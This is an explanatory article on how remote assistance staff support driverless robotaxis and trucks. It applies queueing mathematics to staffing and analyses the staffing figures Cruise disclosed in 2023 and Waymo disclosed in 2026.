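# How a few remote staff support many robotaxis and robots

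## What remote assistance is and how many staff it needs

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person gives to a driverless vehicle from a distance, while the vehicle's own software continues to do the driving. Companies that run robotaxis and driverless trucks in the United States employ agents to do this work from operations centres, which may be in another state or on another continent. The agents respond to vehicles whose software cannot handle a situation alone, such as an unusual road closure or a van parked across the lane.

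Remote assistance is less expensive than putting a safety driver in every car. A test car traditionally carries a safety driver who can take the wheel, which occupies one person for every hour the car is out. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), one of the first mathematical studies of the subject, pointed out that moving that person to a central office lets them help many cars in a day. A company that kept one remote person per car would gain little beyond the chance to pay lower wages somewhere else.

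Unlike a safety driver, a remote assistant shared by several vehicles may be busy with another one when a vehicle needs help. How often that happens depends on the number of vehicles, how often they request help, how long each request takes to answer, and whether requests tend to come at the same time.

### Answering, watching and driving

People use "remote operation" and "teleoperation" for three different jobs, which need very different numbers of staff. BSI (2023), the British standards body, calls these jobs monitoring, assistance and driving in its vocabulary for automated vehicles.

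Remote driving means that a person elsewhere steers, brakes, accelerates or changes gear in real time. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025) uses a definition from the engineering society SAE that also gives the remote driver authority to overrule the software on how the vehicle moves. In remote assistance, the software keeps control of the vehicle's movement. An agent may identify an object in the road, or approve or draw a route around an obstacle, but the software decides whether and how to follow the advice.

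An SAE interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) uses one example to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. A double-parked vehicle is blocking a car's lane, and the only way past crosses a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car signals the operations centre. If the person there drives the car round with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car counts as Level 3 on SAE's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. If the person sends an instruction and the car makes the pass by itself, that is remote assistance, and the car counts as Level 4. A Level 3 system relies on a human who stands ready to take over, while a Level 4 system has to cope even when nobody answers, at least within the area and conditions its makers allow.

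When circumstances exceed what its software can handle, a driverless vehicle should bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group affiliated with SAE, bases its guidance on this. Under AVSC (2023), the vehicle may then ask a human for guidance, suggestions or recommendations, "without direct control of the vehicle". Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that it follows this guidance and that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

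How reassuring this is depends on where the vehicle stops. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has pushed for years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition, because a car standing in a live traffic lane is also stable and stopped. If a car waiting for advice pauses in the lane in a way no human driver would, he argues, Level 3 is arguably the better label for it. (SAE may soon change the term to "mitigated risk condition.") A Level 4 car does not need a fast answer to avoid hitting something. Waiting times matter mainly because a car that stops in an awkward place can hold up everyone behind it, including ambulances.

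Whether someone watching vehicles counts as a remote driver depends on why they are watching. BSI counts a person as a remote driver if they watch the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention, even if they never touch a control. Watching a dashboard for vehicles that have stopped reporting is a different job. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) gives that job to a fleet manager, who checks many vehicles or the whole fleet for abnormalities and passes problems to a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. In a small fleet, one person may do both, becoming a remote operator when they take over a vehicle. A figure for "vehicles per remote operator" can therefore describe a person who glances at thirty vehicles on a map or a person who answers calls from thirty vehicles, and those workloads are very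 different.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a delivery van stopped in the lane with its hazard lights on. The software can't determine whether the van is about to move. When the software's measure of uncertainty rises above a set level, the call threshold, the car requests remote assistance.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described how it handles a car's request for help in its reply to Senator Markey. The request goes to a general pool, where a system assigns it to an available agent certified for that type of question. Questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path leads around an obstacle. The agent has not been watching the car beforehand and works from the question and the car's sensor feeds. Meanwhile, the car's software keeps making decisions. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before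 an agent answers, partly because cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed without help.

The agent's answer can take several forms. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), which the non-profit research organisation MITRE published after visits to operations centres, distinguishes approval from input. In approval, the car proposes options and the agent picks or confirms one. In input, the agent supplies the answer, for example by placing waypoints round the van. Input puts more responsibility on the agent and presumably takes longer. Agents or their colleagues can also start an exchange, to make a car stop or close off an area of the map. These interventions usually bypass the queue, since no car has asked for them.

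The car then checks the advice against the current road conditions, which may have changed since the agent saw them. Waymo cites a recorded case in which an agent suggested a path and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it, then went when the road cleared. The car can also reject the advice. If it accepts, it drives on, and the agent returns to the pool to help another vehicle. Waymo says that if the car loses its connection to the remote staff, it can keep driving safely until it finds an appropriate place to pull over.

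The car's ability to reject advice protects it against bad suggestions but not late ones. It can also add to the staff's workload, because a car that rejects advice may still be stuck and may ask again. Accounts differ somewhat on whether the car is moving during these exchanges. Developers told Rudin and colleagues that vehicles ask for help, receive it and act on it while at a complete stop. Motional, another robotaxi developer, wrote to the senator that its exchanges typically happen at a standstill or at very low speed. Rudin and colleagues note that stopping a truck on a motorway to ask for help would itself be dangerous, so the truck has to send the request early enough to get an answer while it is still moving.

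### What a staffing ratio counts

The number that journalists and regulators ask for is the staffing ratio, vehicles per agent. On its own it means very little.

A hypothetical company owns 1,400 cars. At the busiest hour, 1,000 are on the road and the rest are charging, in the workshop or parked. The company employs 100 agents, 25 of whom are on duty at that hour. It could truthfully report 10, 14, 40 or 56 cars per agent, depending on which cars and agents it counts. Only the figure of 40, the number of cars on the road per agent on duty, helps predict how long a car will wait for an agent.

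Any service that runs day and night employs many more people than it has on duty at one time. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four-day and three-day weeks, for an average of 42 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one position staffed around the clock takes four employees, plus cover for illness and breaks. Waymo's disclosure of about 70 agents on duty and a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles therefore combined the number of staff working at one moment with the size of its whole fleet.

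It also matters which staff are counted. Operations centres employ people who talk to riders, people who handle collisions and people who monitor the fleet, and Rudin and colleagues urge companies to set a ratio for each role. An outsider who sees a single number can't tell which roles it includes.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Telephone companies worked out the mathematics of shared operators a century ago. It starts from the *offered load*, the average number of agents who would be busy if no request ever had to wait:

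a = N × r × S

Here N is the number of vehicles on the road, r is the number of requests each vehicle sends per hour, and S is the handling time, the number of hours one request occupies an agent. The load is a number of people. If it is 20, enough work arrives to keep 20 agents constantly busy, and a team of 20 or fewer will fall further and further behind.

A team somewhat larger than the load keeps up on average, yet some requests still wait, because they come in clumps. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published a formula in 1917 for how many. Call centres still use it, under the name Erlang C, and Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied it to remote vehicle staff. With m agents on duty and a load of a, where m is greater than a, the share of requests that cannot get an agent at once is

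C = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)! + A), where A = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

The exclamation mark stands for a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The terms without A are the relative odds of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m − 1 agents busy. A is the relative odds of finding all of them busy, with or without a queue. The average wait over all requests, including those that do not wait, is

W = C × S / (m − a)

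and the requests that do wait spend S/(m − a) in the queue on average.

As an invented example, suppose each car sends 1.2 requests per hour and each request takes one minute to handle. With 100 cars on the road, the load is 100 × 1.2 × 1/60 = 2. With four agents on duty, A = (16/24) × (4/2) = 1.33, the denominator is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33 + 1.33 = 7.67, and C = 0.174. About 17% of requests therefore wait, and the average wait over all requests is 5.2 seconds. Now suppose the fleet grows to 1,000 cars with 25 agents.

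| Cars on the road | Offered load | Agents on duty | Cars per agent | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 17.4% | 5.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 20.9% | 2.5 seconds |

In the bigger operation, each agent supports 40 cars instead of 25, yet the average wait is half as long. If the company had kept its old ratio of 25 cars per agent, it would have 40 agents, and only about one request in 18,000 would have to wait.

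The reason is that random clumps partly cancel out. When requests arrive independently, the number in progress at any moment varies around the load by roughly the square root of the load. That is 1.4 for a load of 2, most of the load itself, but only 4.5 for a load of 20. Hence the rule of thumb known as square-root staffing:

m ≈ a + β√a

The factor β (beta) sets the quality of service. It is 1.4 for the small team in the example and 1.1 for the large one. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) traces this staffing rule from Erlang to Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt. In 1981 they proved that if staff grow in this way as the system gets larger, the share of requests that wait approaches a fixed value strictly between 0 and 1. That value is 1/(1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)), where φ(β) is the height of the standard normal curve at β and Φ(β) is the area under the curve to the left of β. With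 β = 1, about 22% of requests wait. The rule is only approximate for small teams, so a company with four agents should use Erlang's formula instead.

In the example, each car produces 1.2 minutes of work per hour, so one agent can support at most 50 cars. Only fewer requests or quicker answers can raise that limit. By the square-root rule, a fleet of 10,000 would need about 216 agents, or one for every 46 cars, so most of the gain from size has come by the first thousand or so cars. A large fleet also needs relatively few extra agents to provide good service. At 1,000 cars, going from 25 agents to 32 cuts the share of requests that wait from 21% to under 1%. Goodall found the same thing at a larger scale, where tightening his target for failures from one in a hundred to one in a billion took only 6.3% more operators.

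All of this holds only if the pool is really shared. Rudin and colleagues contrast centres that assign each agent to a fixed set of vehicles with centres that send every request to the next free agent, and they judge that the fixed sets need more staff for the same fleet. In the example, ten separate teams of four, each with its own hundred cars, need 40 agents to do roughly what 25 can do together. However, agents with a fixed set already know what their cars are doing when a request comes in, while agents on a shared queue do not. Waymo's practice of certifying agents for particular types of question also makes a pool more like separate teams, since if only five of 25 agents can draw a path, only those five can take the requests that need one.

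### What the published studies assume

The request rate is invented because companies keep the real one private. Waymo and May Mobility told Senator Markey that the frequency of requests was confidential business information. Goodall instead used the rate at which test cars in California switched out of automated mode, which for Waymo's cars in 2018 was once in about 397 hours of driving. Assuming that rate and one to ten minutes per request, he calculated that 4,074 to 37,538 remote operators could look after every car in the United States. These totals count everyone employed, with two 12-hour shifts a day and as many staff off as on. For comparison, the United States has about 4.4 million paid drivers.

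That estimate is reliable only if test-car disengagements are a good proxy for requests for help. Goodall warned that future vehicles might request help more often than the test cars disengaged, and a car that requests help even when it could continue without it will do so far more often. The hypothetical rate of 1.2 requests an hour is nearly 500 times his figure. His method still works with higher rates. In his table, one request per vehicle-hour, lasting one minute, would require about 1.4 million operators.

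Remote driving needs far more staff than remote assistance because its handling time is longer. If a person drives the whole trip from a desk, S is the length of the trip. A thousand cars making two 20-minute trips an hour would then keep 667 remote drivers busy on average, compared with 20 agents in the assistance example. In *Human in the Loop Automation*, Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025) use a queueing model that includes the cars' locations to study how far the number of remote drivers in a ride-hailing service can fall below the number of vehicles. They find three regimes, which depend on the number of vehicles relative to the workload. A service can need fewer drivers than cars because cars spend some time without a trip, and a driver who finishes a trip in one car can start the next in another. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*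 (2023) examines the same trade-off between number of operators and service level for trucks. The staffing ratios in these studies do not apply to remote assistance.

Erlang's formula also makes other assumptions that don't quite fit remote assistance. It treats all agents and all requests as alike. It assumes that every request waits until an agent handles it, but Waymo says most requests end because the car resolves the situation itself, so real queues are shorter than the formula predicts. It also assumes that each agent handles one request at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment in which remote operators guided vehicles past road works, found that people could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. Those operators were alert and rested, so the results may not hold for operators at the end of a night shift.

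### When requests come together

The assumption that requests arrive independently matters more than any of these departures, because the whole advantage of a large pool depends on it. If a single event can make many cars need help at once, surges in requests from some cars are no longer offset by lulls from others, and adding cars makes the surge larger. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals.

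Daw and colleagues modeled how many staff are needed when requests arrive in batches. Their batches come from an unusual design in which a car that needs help sends out many simulated versions of the next few moments and many people answer them together. The mathematics applies more widely, and they suggest that sufficiently rapid bursts of requests may closely resemble batches. In their model, the staff needed grows in direct proportion to batch size but less than proportionally with the arrival rate. For example, using estimates for whole metropolitan areas, Los Angeles has about twice the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times the staff. They conclude that a manager who treats batches as just a higher rate of single requests will always have too few people.

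In a simple version of Daw and colleagues' model, requests arriving in batches of n produce the same average number in progress as single requests, but (n + 1)/2 times the variance. In the invented example of a thousand cars, if the same 20 requests a minute arrived in groups of ten, the company would need roughly 32 agents instead of 25 for similar service. This estimate is rough because it relies on a normal approximation that Daw and colleagues offer only for intuition.

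A one-off shock is worse, especially for the large team, because pooling let the company cut the spare capacity needed to clear a backlog. Suppose one car in ten requests help in the same minute, on top of the ordinary flow. The small team gets ten extra requests. It can answer four a minute while two new ones arrive, so it clears the backlog in about five minutes. The large team gets a hundred extra requests. It can answer 25 a minute while 20 new ones arrive, so it needs about twenty minutes.

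Goodall tested his staffing against a disaster by adding a million vehicles to the national peak hour, as if people were fleeing an attack. On the night shift, 57% of requests then had to wait, but the average wait over all requests was only 8 seconds. That is reassuring, but the test raised only the number of vehicles (N) and kept each vehicle's request rate (r) the same as on an ordinary day. People fleeing an attack would meet blocked roads, police cordons and dead traffic signals, which are the kinds of things that make driverless cars request help.

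Besides hiring, companies can address this by spreading one pool of staff over many cities, so that a local event affects only part of the fleet, though a software or phone network fault may still affect all of it. They can also lower N, as Zoox says it does by making fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy. Another option is to plan demand. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) schedules vehicles so that the number of remote controllers in use stays within a set limit in every time interval, which works for difficulties that planners can predict. Companies can also triage requests when there are more than staff can handle, but Smith has observed that the industry's systems for triaging and reassigning these requests are inadequate, and that poor systems can cause spiralling delays much worse than the staff shortage alone would.

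Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal whether operators can cope when many vehicles need help at once. Rudin and colleagues describe setting the number of vehicles per operator by trial, in which a company gives each operator more vehicles until failures appear and then settles near that point. If the trials contain only independent requests, the resulting ratio will be based on ordinary days.

### The call threshold is also a staffing decision

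The request rate is partly a design choice, because engineers decide how uncertain the software can be before it requests help. A lower threshold means more requests. Better software reduces them, and Waymo reports that its requests per mile have fallen materially over time.

A low threshold for asking can cause long waits in a lean pool, though a cautious engineer will want one because asking looks safe. If a software update makes the thousand invented cars 20% readier to ask, r goes from 1.2 to 1.44 and the load from 20 to 24. With the same 25 agents, the share of requests that wait jumps from 21% to 78%, and the average wait over all requests rises from 2.5 seconds to 47. The company would need 29 or 30 agents to bring waits back to roughly their earlier level. If requests rose by 25% instead, the load would equal the number of agents and the queue would grow without limit. The same 20%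 update would have little effect on the hundred-car company, which has proportionally more slack. There, 29% of requests would wait, and the average wait would be 11 seconds. A wrong forecast does the same damage, and *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) deals with staffing when managers do not know the arrival rate in advance.

The extra requests are also the least useful, because they come from situations where the software was only slightly uncertain and would usually have been right. In a first-come, first-served queue, a badly stuck car still has to wait behind them. They may be quicker to answer, which would lower the average handling time and offset some of the added load, but no company has published figures showing how much.

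A car that asks for help early gives the agent time to understand the scene before the car has to stop, but some early requests will turn out to be unnecessary. Rudin and colleagues compare this to research on aircraft collision warnings, where warning pilots too early produced too many false alarms and warning them too late led to clumsy manoeuvres. Pilots in that research preferred ten minutes' notice to six. But each pilot was flying only one aircraft, whereas remote agents are shared between cars, so an unnecessary request takes an agent away from another car.

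One response is to have central software help decide which cars get attention, rather than leaving it to each car's own threshold for requesting help. *FleetAgent* (2026) tries to identify from short messages which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need an operator. Some researchers in robot learning have instead started from the hours of human time available and chosen the threshold that uses them up. Either way, the people who tune the software and the people who schedule the shifts both affect how long cars wait for help. If the first group lowers the threshold without telling the second, the cars will ask more often and wait longer for each answer.

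## Disclosed staffing at Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

Cruise and Waymo are the two American robotaxi companies that have published enough about their remote staff for outsiders to do some arithmetic. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, published its figures in November 2023, after it had stopped its driverless service. Waymo followed in February 2026, while Senator Markey was questioning the industry. Cruise disclosed the share of driving time its cars spent in remote assistance, which is close to a direct measure of workload, whereas Waymo disclosed how many agents were on duty but not how busy they were.

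### Cruise's 2 to 4%

In early November 2023 the New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with Cruise's operations, that workers intervened to help the company's cars every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder and chief executive, replied on Hacker News that the cars were in remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time on average, in complex urban environments. A spokesperson then told CNBC that Cruise had roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, that cars opened a session every four to five miles, and that agents answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces both statements.

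The 2 to 4% is the request rate multiplied by the handling time, so it is the offered load of a single car. Multiplying it by the number of cars per agent shows how much of an agent's time those cars took up:

15 cars × 2% = 0.3 of an agent

20 cars × 4% = 0.8 of an agent

So an agent was busy between 30% and 80% of the time on average. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the three-second answers. The Times put Cruise's fleet at 400 cars. If all 400 had shared 20 agents who were each busy 80% of the time, then by Erlang's formula about a quarter of requests would have waited, most of them for more than three seconds. Cruise's agents were probably much less busy than that. Vogt said Cruise deliberately overstaffed because its fleet was small and it had to handle "localized bursts" of requests. He expected a larger fleet to need fewer agents per car.

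He also wrote that 2 to 4% was already low enough to leave little financial reason to reduce it. That is plausible on ordinary days, since one agent per 15 to 20 cars adds only 5 to 7% of a worker to each car on the road. But a 2 to 4% load limits growth, because one agent can support at most 25 to 50 cars, however large the pool.

The mileage figure allows a guess at the request rate and handling time separately. Cruise gave no average speed, but if it was 12 miles an hour including stops, each car opened 2.4 to 3 sessions an hour, and the average session lasted between 24 seconds and a minute. That request rate is roughly a thousand times the one Goodall took from Waymo's test-car disengagements in 2018. At least for Cruise, he was right to warn that cars might request help far more often than they disengaged. The invented fleet in the previous section made 1.2 one-minute requests an hour,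 which puts its total help time per car at the bottom of Cruise's range.

Vogt said that the Times's figure counted every session a car opened, whether or not a human intervened, and that the car itself resolved many of them before a human looked. Many others were quick requests for confirmation, and a few were long exchanges in which an agent guided the car through a tricky spot. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, cars often opened a session before they were certain they needed help, for example when construction blocked the planned path. If the 2 to 4% includes time when a session was open but nobody was attending to it, the multiplication overstates how busy agents were.

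### How one agent per 15 cars fits with 1.5 workers per car

The Times also reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise's ratio of one agent per 15 cars works out to 0.07 per vehicle, but the two figures cover different people. Vogt believed the Times had included staff who clean, charge and maintain the cars. The Times's figure presumably also covers everyone on the payroll, while Cruise's ratio covers agents on duty at a given time.

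At 1.5 workers per vehicle, a fleet of 400 cars would have 600 workers. If every car were out at once, one agent per 15 cars would mean 27 agents on duty, which takes about 110 employees to sustain around the clock. That would leave nearly 500 people for all the other work.

Even 1.5 workers per car may be a saving, because a taxi that is on the road day and night needs about four drivers working 42 hours a week each, not counting repair staff. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) presents cost models of a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service, based on observations of commercial services, company and regulatory documents, and interviews with 27 experts. In these models, robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76%, according to *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*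 (Salvador, 2026). The result depends on assumed staffing ratios, so it isn't evidence of the real ones.

In the same models, whether a robotaxi can compete depended most on how much of the time it is in use and how many miles it covers in a year. Companies therefore have a reason to answer requests quickly, because an expensive car earns nothing while it waits for an agent. They have much less reason to employ spare staff who would be needed on only a few days a year.

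The remaining jobs are parts of what the driver used to do. A taxi driver wipes up a spilled drink, but in a Waymo car a remote agent may answer a question about whether the cabin is clean, and a depot worker does the wiping. *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026) used government occupation data, observation and interviews to study such changes across the whole taxi service. It found that automation spreads some tasks over several roles, merges others into a new or larger job, and creates roles to support the automated system. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker about cleaning human faeces off the back seats. Some of the new cleaners used to drive for Lyft, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026).

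This other labour and remote assistance partly substitute for each other. If remote advice can't free a car, someone has to go to it, which takes far longer than a remote session. A company with very few remote agents per car may still have many other workers per car, and may depend on them most when remote help fails.

### What became of Cruise

Cruise had already halved its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine in August 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that on 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which pinned her underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and officials accused the company of leaving out key facts about the crash. According to Michigan Public (2023), Cruise said it had shown regulators the whole video immediately,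 while the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it received the footage ten days later, only after asking for it. Cruise grounded nearly 1,000 cars nationwide, more than twice the fleet the Times counted, perhaps because the larger number includes cars with safety drivers.

Vogt resigned that November. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved its technical work into driver assistance for ordinary cars.

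More agents would not have prevented the dragging. The safety researcher Phil Koopman points out in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the car did not wait for remote help before moving again. Having agents who answer within three seconds does not help if the car acts before anyone answers. Koopman wants companies to make their cars request help whenever it would reduce a risk, even if that makes their efficiency figures look worse. He adds that the more readily cars request help, the larger the surges of requests that companies must staff for.

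### Waymo's pool of agents

Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and 3,000 vehicles. The vehicles drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Waymo's reply to Senator Markey, written the same day, gives much more detail about who the agents are and how they work.

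About half of Waymo's agents work at two sites in the United States, one in Arizona and one in Michigan. The other half work at two sites in different cities in the Philippines. If one site fails, the system automatically sends its work to the others. Manila is 16 hours ahead of San Francisco in winter, so agents in the Philippines could cover the American night on an afternoon shift, though Waymo doesn't give that as a reason for the arrangement.

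An agent who takes a request from the shared pool is typically free again within seconds. Waymo certifies agents by request type, and its software enforces this by giving them only the tools they have qualified to use.

Waymo's Event Response Team handles the most complex work. Its members are the company's most senior agents, and all of them are in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to riders and police, collect data for reports to regulators and arrange towing. They also have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph and leave the travel lane of a fast road. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

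The 70 include this team. If the split on duty matches the split in the workforce, at most about 35 agents could handle a collision or a call from the police at any moment. The number is probably lower, since some of the American agents may not belong to the team. Emergencies therefore draw on a much smaller pool of agents than everyday requests do, and they can occupy those agents for far longer than a question about a path would.

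#### Shifts, training and the audit

Typical shifts run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Each overlaps the next by an hour so agents can hand over without a gap. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 290 employees working 40 hours a week, plus cover for holidays and illness. Waymo hasn't published how many agents it employs.

New Waymo agents attend lectures, watch experienced colleagues, practise on recordings of real events, and work on the live tools under supervision. They must pass a test for each request type before they can answer it live, and they recertify every six months. Waymo withdraws certification immediately after a mistake, and the agent must retrain before returning. It also randomly tests 45% of agents for drugs and alcohol every three months.

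Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time. Both are sensible measures for a shared queue, where a slow answer delays the next car, but they can conflict. Taking an extra ten seconds to look for a cyclist worsens an agent's handling time and may improve correctness. Waymo does not say how it weighs the two. Tired agents can log out whenever they like, and the system then stops sending them requests. This helps the quality of answers, but it would also shrink the pool during a long surge, when agents are most likely to be tired.

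In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme. Its auditors spent several days at one of the centres, reviewed training and daily operations, and checked whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. They confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the AVSC guidance. Waymo announced the result in November 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout. Its summary of the audit covers how agents work but does not mention any test of whether there are enough of them when unusually many cars need help.

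#### Distance and licences

The Philippine centres have drawn more political criticism than the staffing level has. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objected in *Remote Back Seat Operators* to the extra delay and to half of Waymo's agents not needing a US driving licence. None of the other six companies it questioned uses overseas staff.

The median latency (signal delay) is about 150 milliseconds one way for the American centres and 250 for the Philippine ones. Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, and notes that its American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The senator's office replies that the overseas figure is two-thirds higher. Both are right, but the difference adds about a fifth of a second to a round trip, and Waymo says that cars wait an average of "a matter of seconds" for an answer.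 Most of that time must be spent assigning the request, reading the scene and entering a reply. An extra fifth of a second could be dangerous in remote driving, but the length of the queue is a bigger concern when staff give advice that the car checks against what it currently sees.

The point about licences is harder to dismiss. Philippine agents hold a local licence, must have a clean record and reasonably good English, and learn US road rules in training. Whether that is as good as a US licence depends on how well Waymo trains and tests them, which outsiders can't judge. The car can also refuse bad advice, but that protection failed at least once, with a school bus in Austin.

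### What 70 agents can do in a week

Although Waymo disclosed no workload, its figures do put an upper limit on how much help its agents can give. Seventy agents on duty for 168 hours a week make

70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week.

In that time the fleet drives about four million miles and provides about 400,000 rides. Dividing gives

4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour

11,760 × 3,600 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds of agent time per ride.

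The 106 seconds include all of agents' time on duty, including waiting for the next request, handing over to the next shift and spending an hour on a collision. Actual help per ride must be lower. If agents spent half their time on requests, the average ride would get 53 seconds of help, and if they spent 30%, it would get 32 seconds. The average also doesn't describe a typical ride, because most rides may involve no human help at all while a few need ten minutes of it.

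This ceiling allows for frequent requests. If each request took 20 seconds and agents never paused, they could handle about five per ride, or one every two miles, since the fleet drives about ten miles for each ride it provides. The numbers don't show that Waymo's cars request help that often, but they don't rule it out. They do rule out constant human control, since one person can't drive 340 miles of city streets in an hour.

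The 11,760-hour ceiling covers only remote assistance agents. It excludes the hours of customer support staff and people who drive out to rescue a car, though both groups also help.

#### Why 1:43 is not a workload

Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives one agent for about every 43 vehicles. Waymo hasn't published this as its staffing ratio, though people often treat it as one, and the 3,000 include vehicles that are off the road. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of how to run electric robotaxi fleets, notes that companies often rely on one or a few central depots, and that each visit includes cleaning and safety checks as well as charging. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that Waymo doesn't disclose how many vehicles are in service.

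The weekly mileage can be used to estimate how many cars are driving at once. If the cars average 15 mph, including time stopped at traffic lights, four million miles a week takes about 267,000 hours of driving. That is an average of 1,590 cars driving at any moment, or 23 per agent. Waymo doesn't publish the average speed either, so the table shows results for several speeds.

| Assumed average speed | Cars driving at an average moment | Driving cars per agent on duty | Most driving time agents could cover |
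|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 1,980 | 28 | 3.5% |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 | 4.4% |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 | 5.9% |
| 25 mph | 950 | 14 | 7.4% |

These ratios are not far from the 15 to 20 driverless cars per agent that Cruise reported. The last column shows the share of driving time for which agents could help if they were never idle. Cruise's cars used help for 2 to 4% of their driving time. At 15 mph, cars that needed as much help as Cruise's would keep Waymo's 70 agents busy between 45% and 91% of the time. A company could operate with agents that busy, at least at the lower end of that range. So the figure of 43 is no evidence that Waymo's cars in 2026 needed less help than Cruise's did in 2023, although they may well have.

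The real load may be well below the ceiling. Agents who were busy 91% of the time on average would fall behind whenever demand rose in the evening, making it hard to keep the average response time to seconds. But a low average can still include a few very long waits, and Waymo has published no figure comparable to Cruise's for the share of sessions answered within three seconds.

Demand also changes over the day. If 2,500 cars were in service on a Friday evening with 70 agents on duty, each agent would support about 36 cars, while at 4 a.m. each might support ten. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, so the number of agents on duty may rise and fall with demand around the average of 70.

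### Requests that end without an answer

Waymo told the senator that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its software performs, partly because the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. For example, a car might stop behind a van, send a request, and drive on four seconds later because the van has left.

Requests shouldn't be treated as a count of failures, because the car may resolve one before an agent answers, but they can still take up agents' time. Vogt described sessions that the car resolved before the human even looked at them, which take up no agent time. Waymo says instead that the car resolves the question before an agent "even provides an answer", and by then an agent may have opened the request and begun to study the scene. A pool of agents that receives many such requests is busier than a count of answers would suggest.

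Whether a request resolves itself also depends on its cause. A van blocking the road usually moves or leaves a gap, but a dead traffic signal can stay dark for hours. If many cars meet a lasting obstacle at once, fewer of their requests will resolve themselves, and each agent will have to answer more. The statement that most requests resolve themselves therefore describes ordinary days and may be least true during a surge.

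Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen, but not from what level or by how much. If requests per mile fell by 20% while mileage doubled, agents would still get 60% more requests. The remaining requests might also take longer on average, because software improvements probably remove the easy questions first. Waymo expects the rate to keep falling and says that its staffing will change accordingly. It could therefore keep the same number of agents as the fleet grows without necessarily making the service worse. Without the request rate and handling time, an outsider can't tell whether the agents still have enough time for each request or have too much work.

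### What Waymo withholds

Senator Markey asked each company how often its cars use remote assistance and in what share of sessions the human's input changes the car's plan. He also asked for internal policies, including ratios of agents to vehicles. Waymo declined to provide this information in a letter that might become public. It said request rates would show competitors in the United States and abroad how its engineering was progressing and how it planned to expand. It gave the same reason for withholding its ratio and operating procedures, and added that releasing them would create a national security risk. It offered to keep talking to the senator's office.

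All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. The senator's office objected that the public needs this information to judge how autonomous the cars are, and that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims even if no human ever steers.

Waymo has a point about raw requests, since a car that requests help early and often may be safer than one that rarely does. Ranking companies by requests per mile would reward them for raising the threshold at which their cars request help, which is the pressure Koopman worries about. But the senator's second question, about how often human input changes the plan, largely avoids this problem, and Waymo declined to answer that too. The competitive argument is also weaker for some figures than for others. Cruise published its share of time in assistance and its cars per agent. Waymo has published its fleet size and the number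 of agents on duty, so competitors can already make the calculations above.

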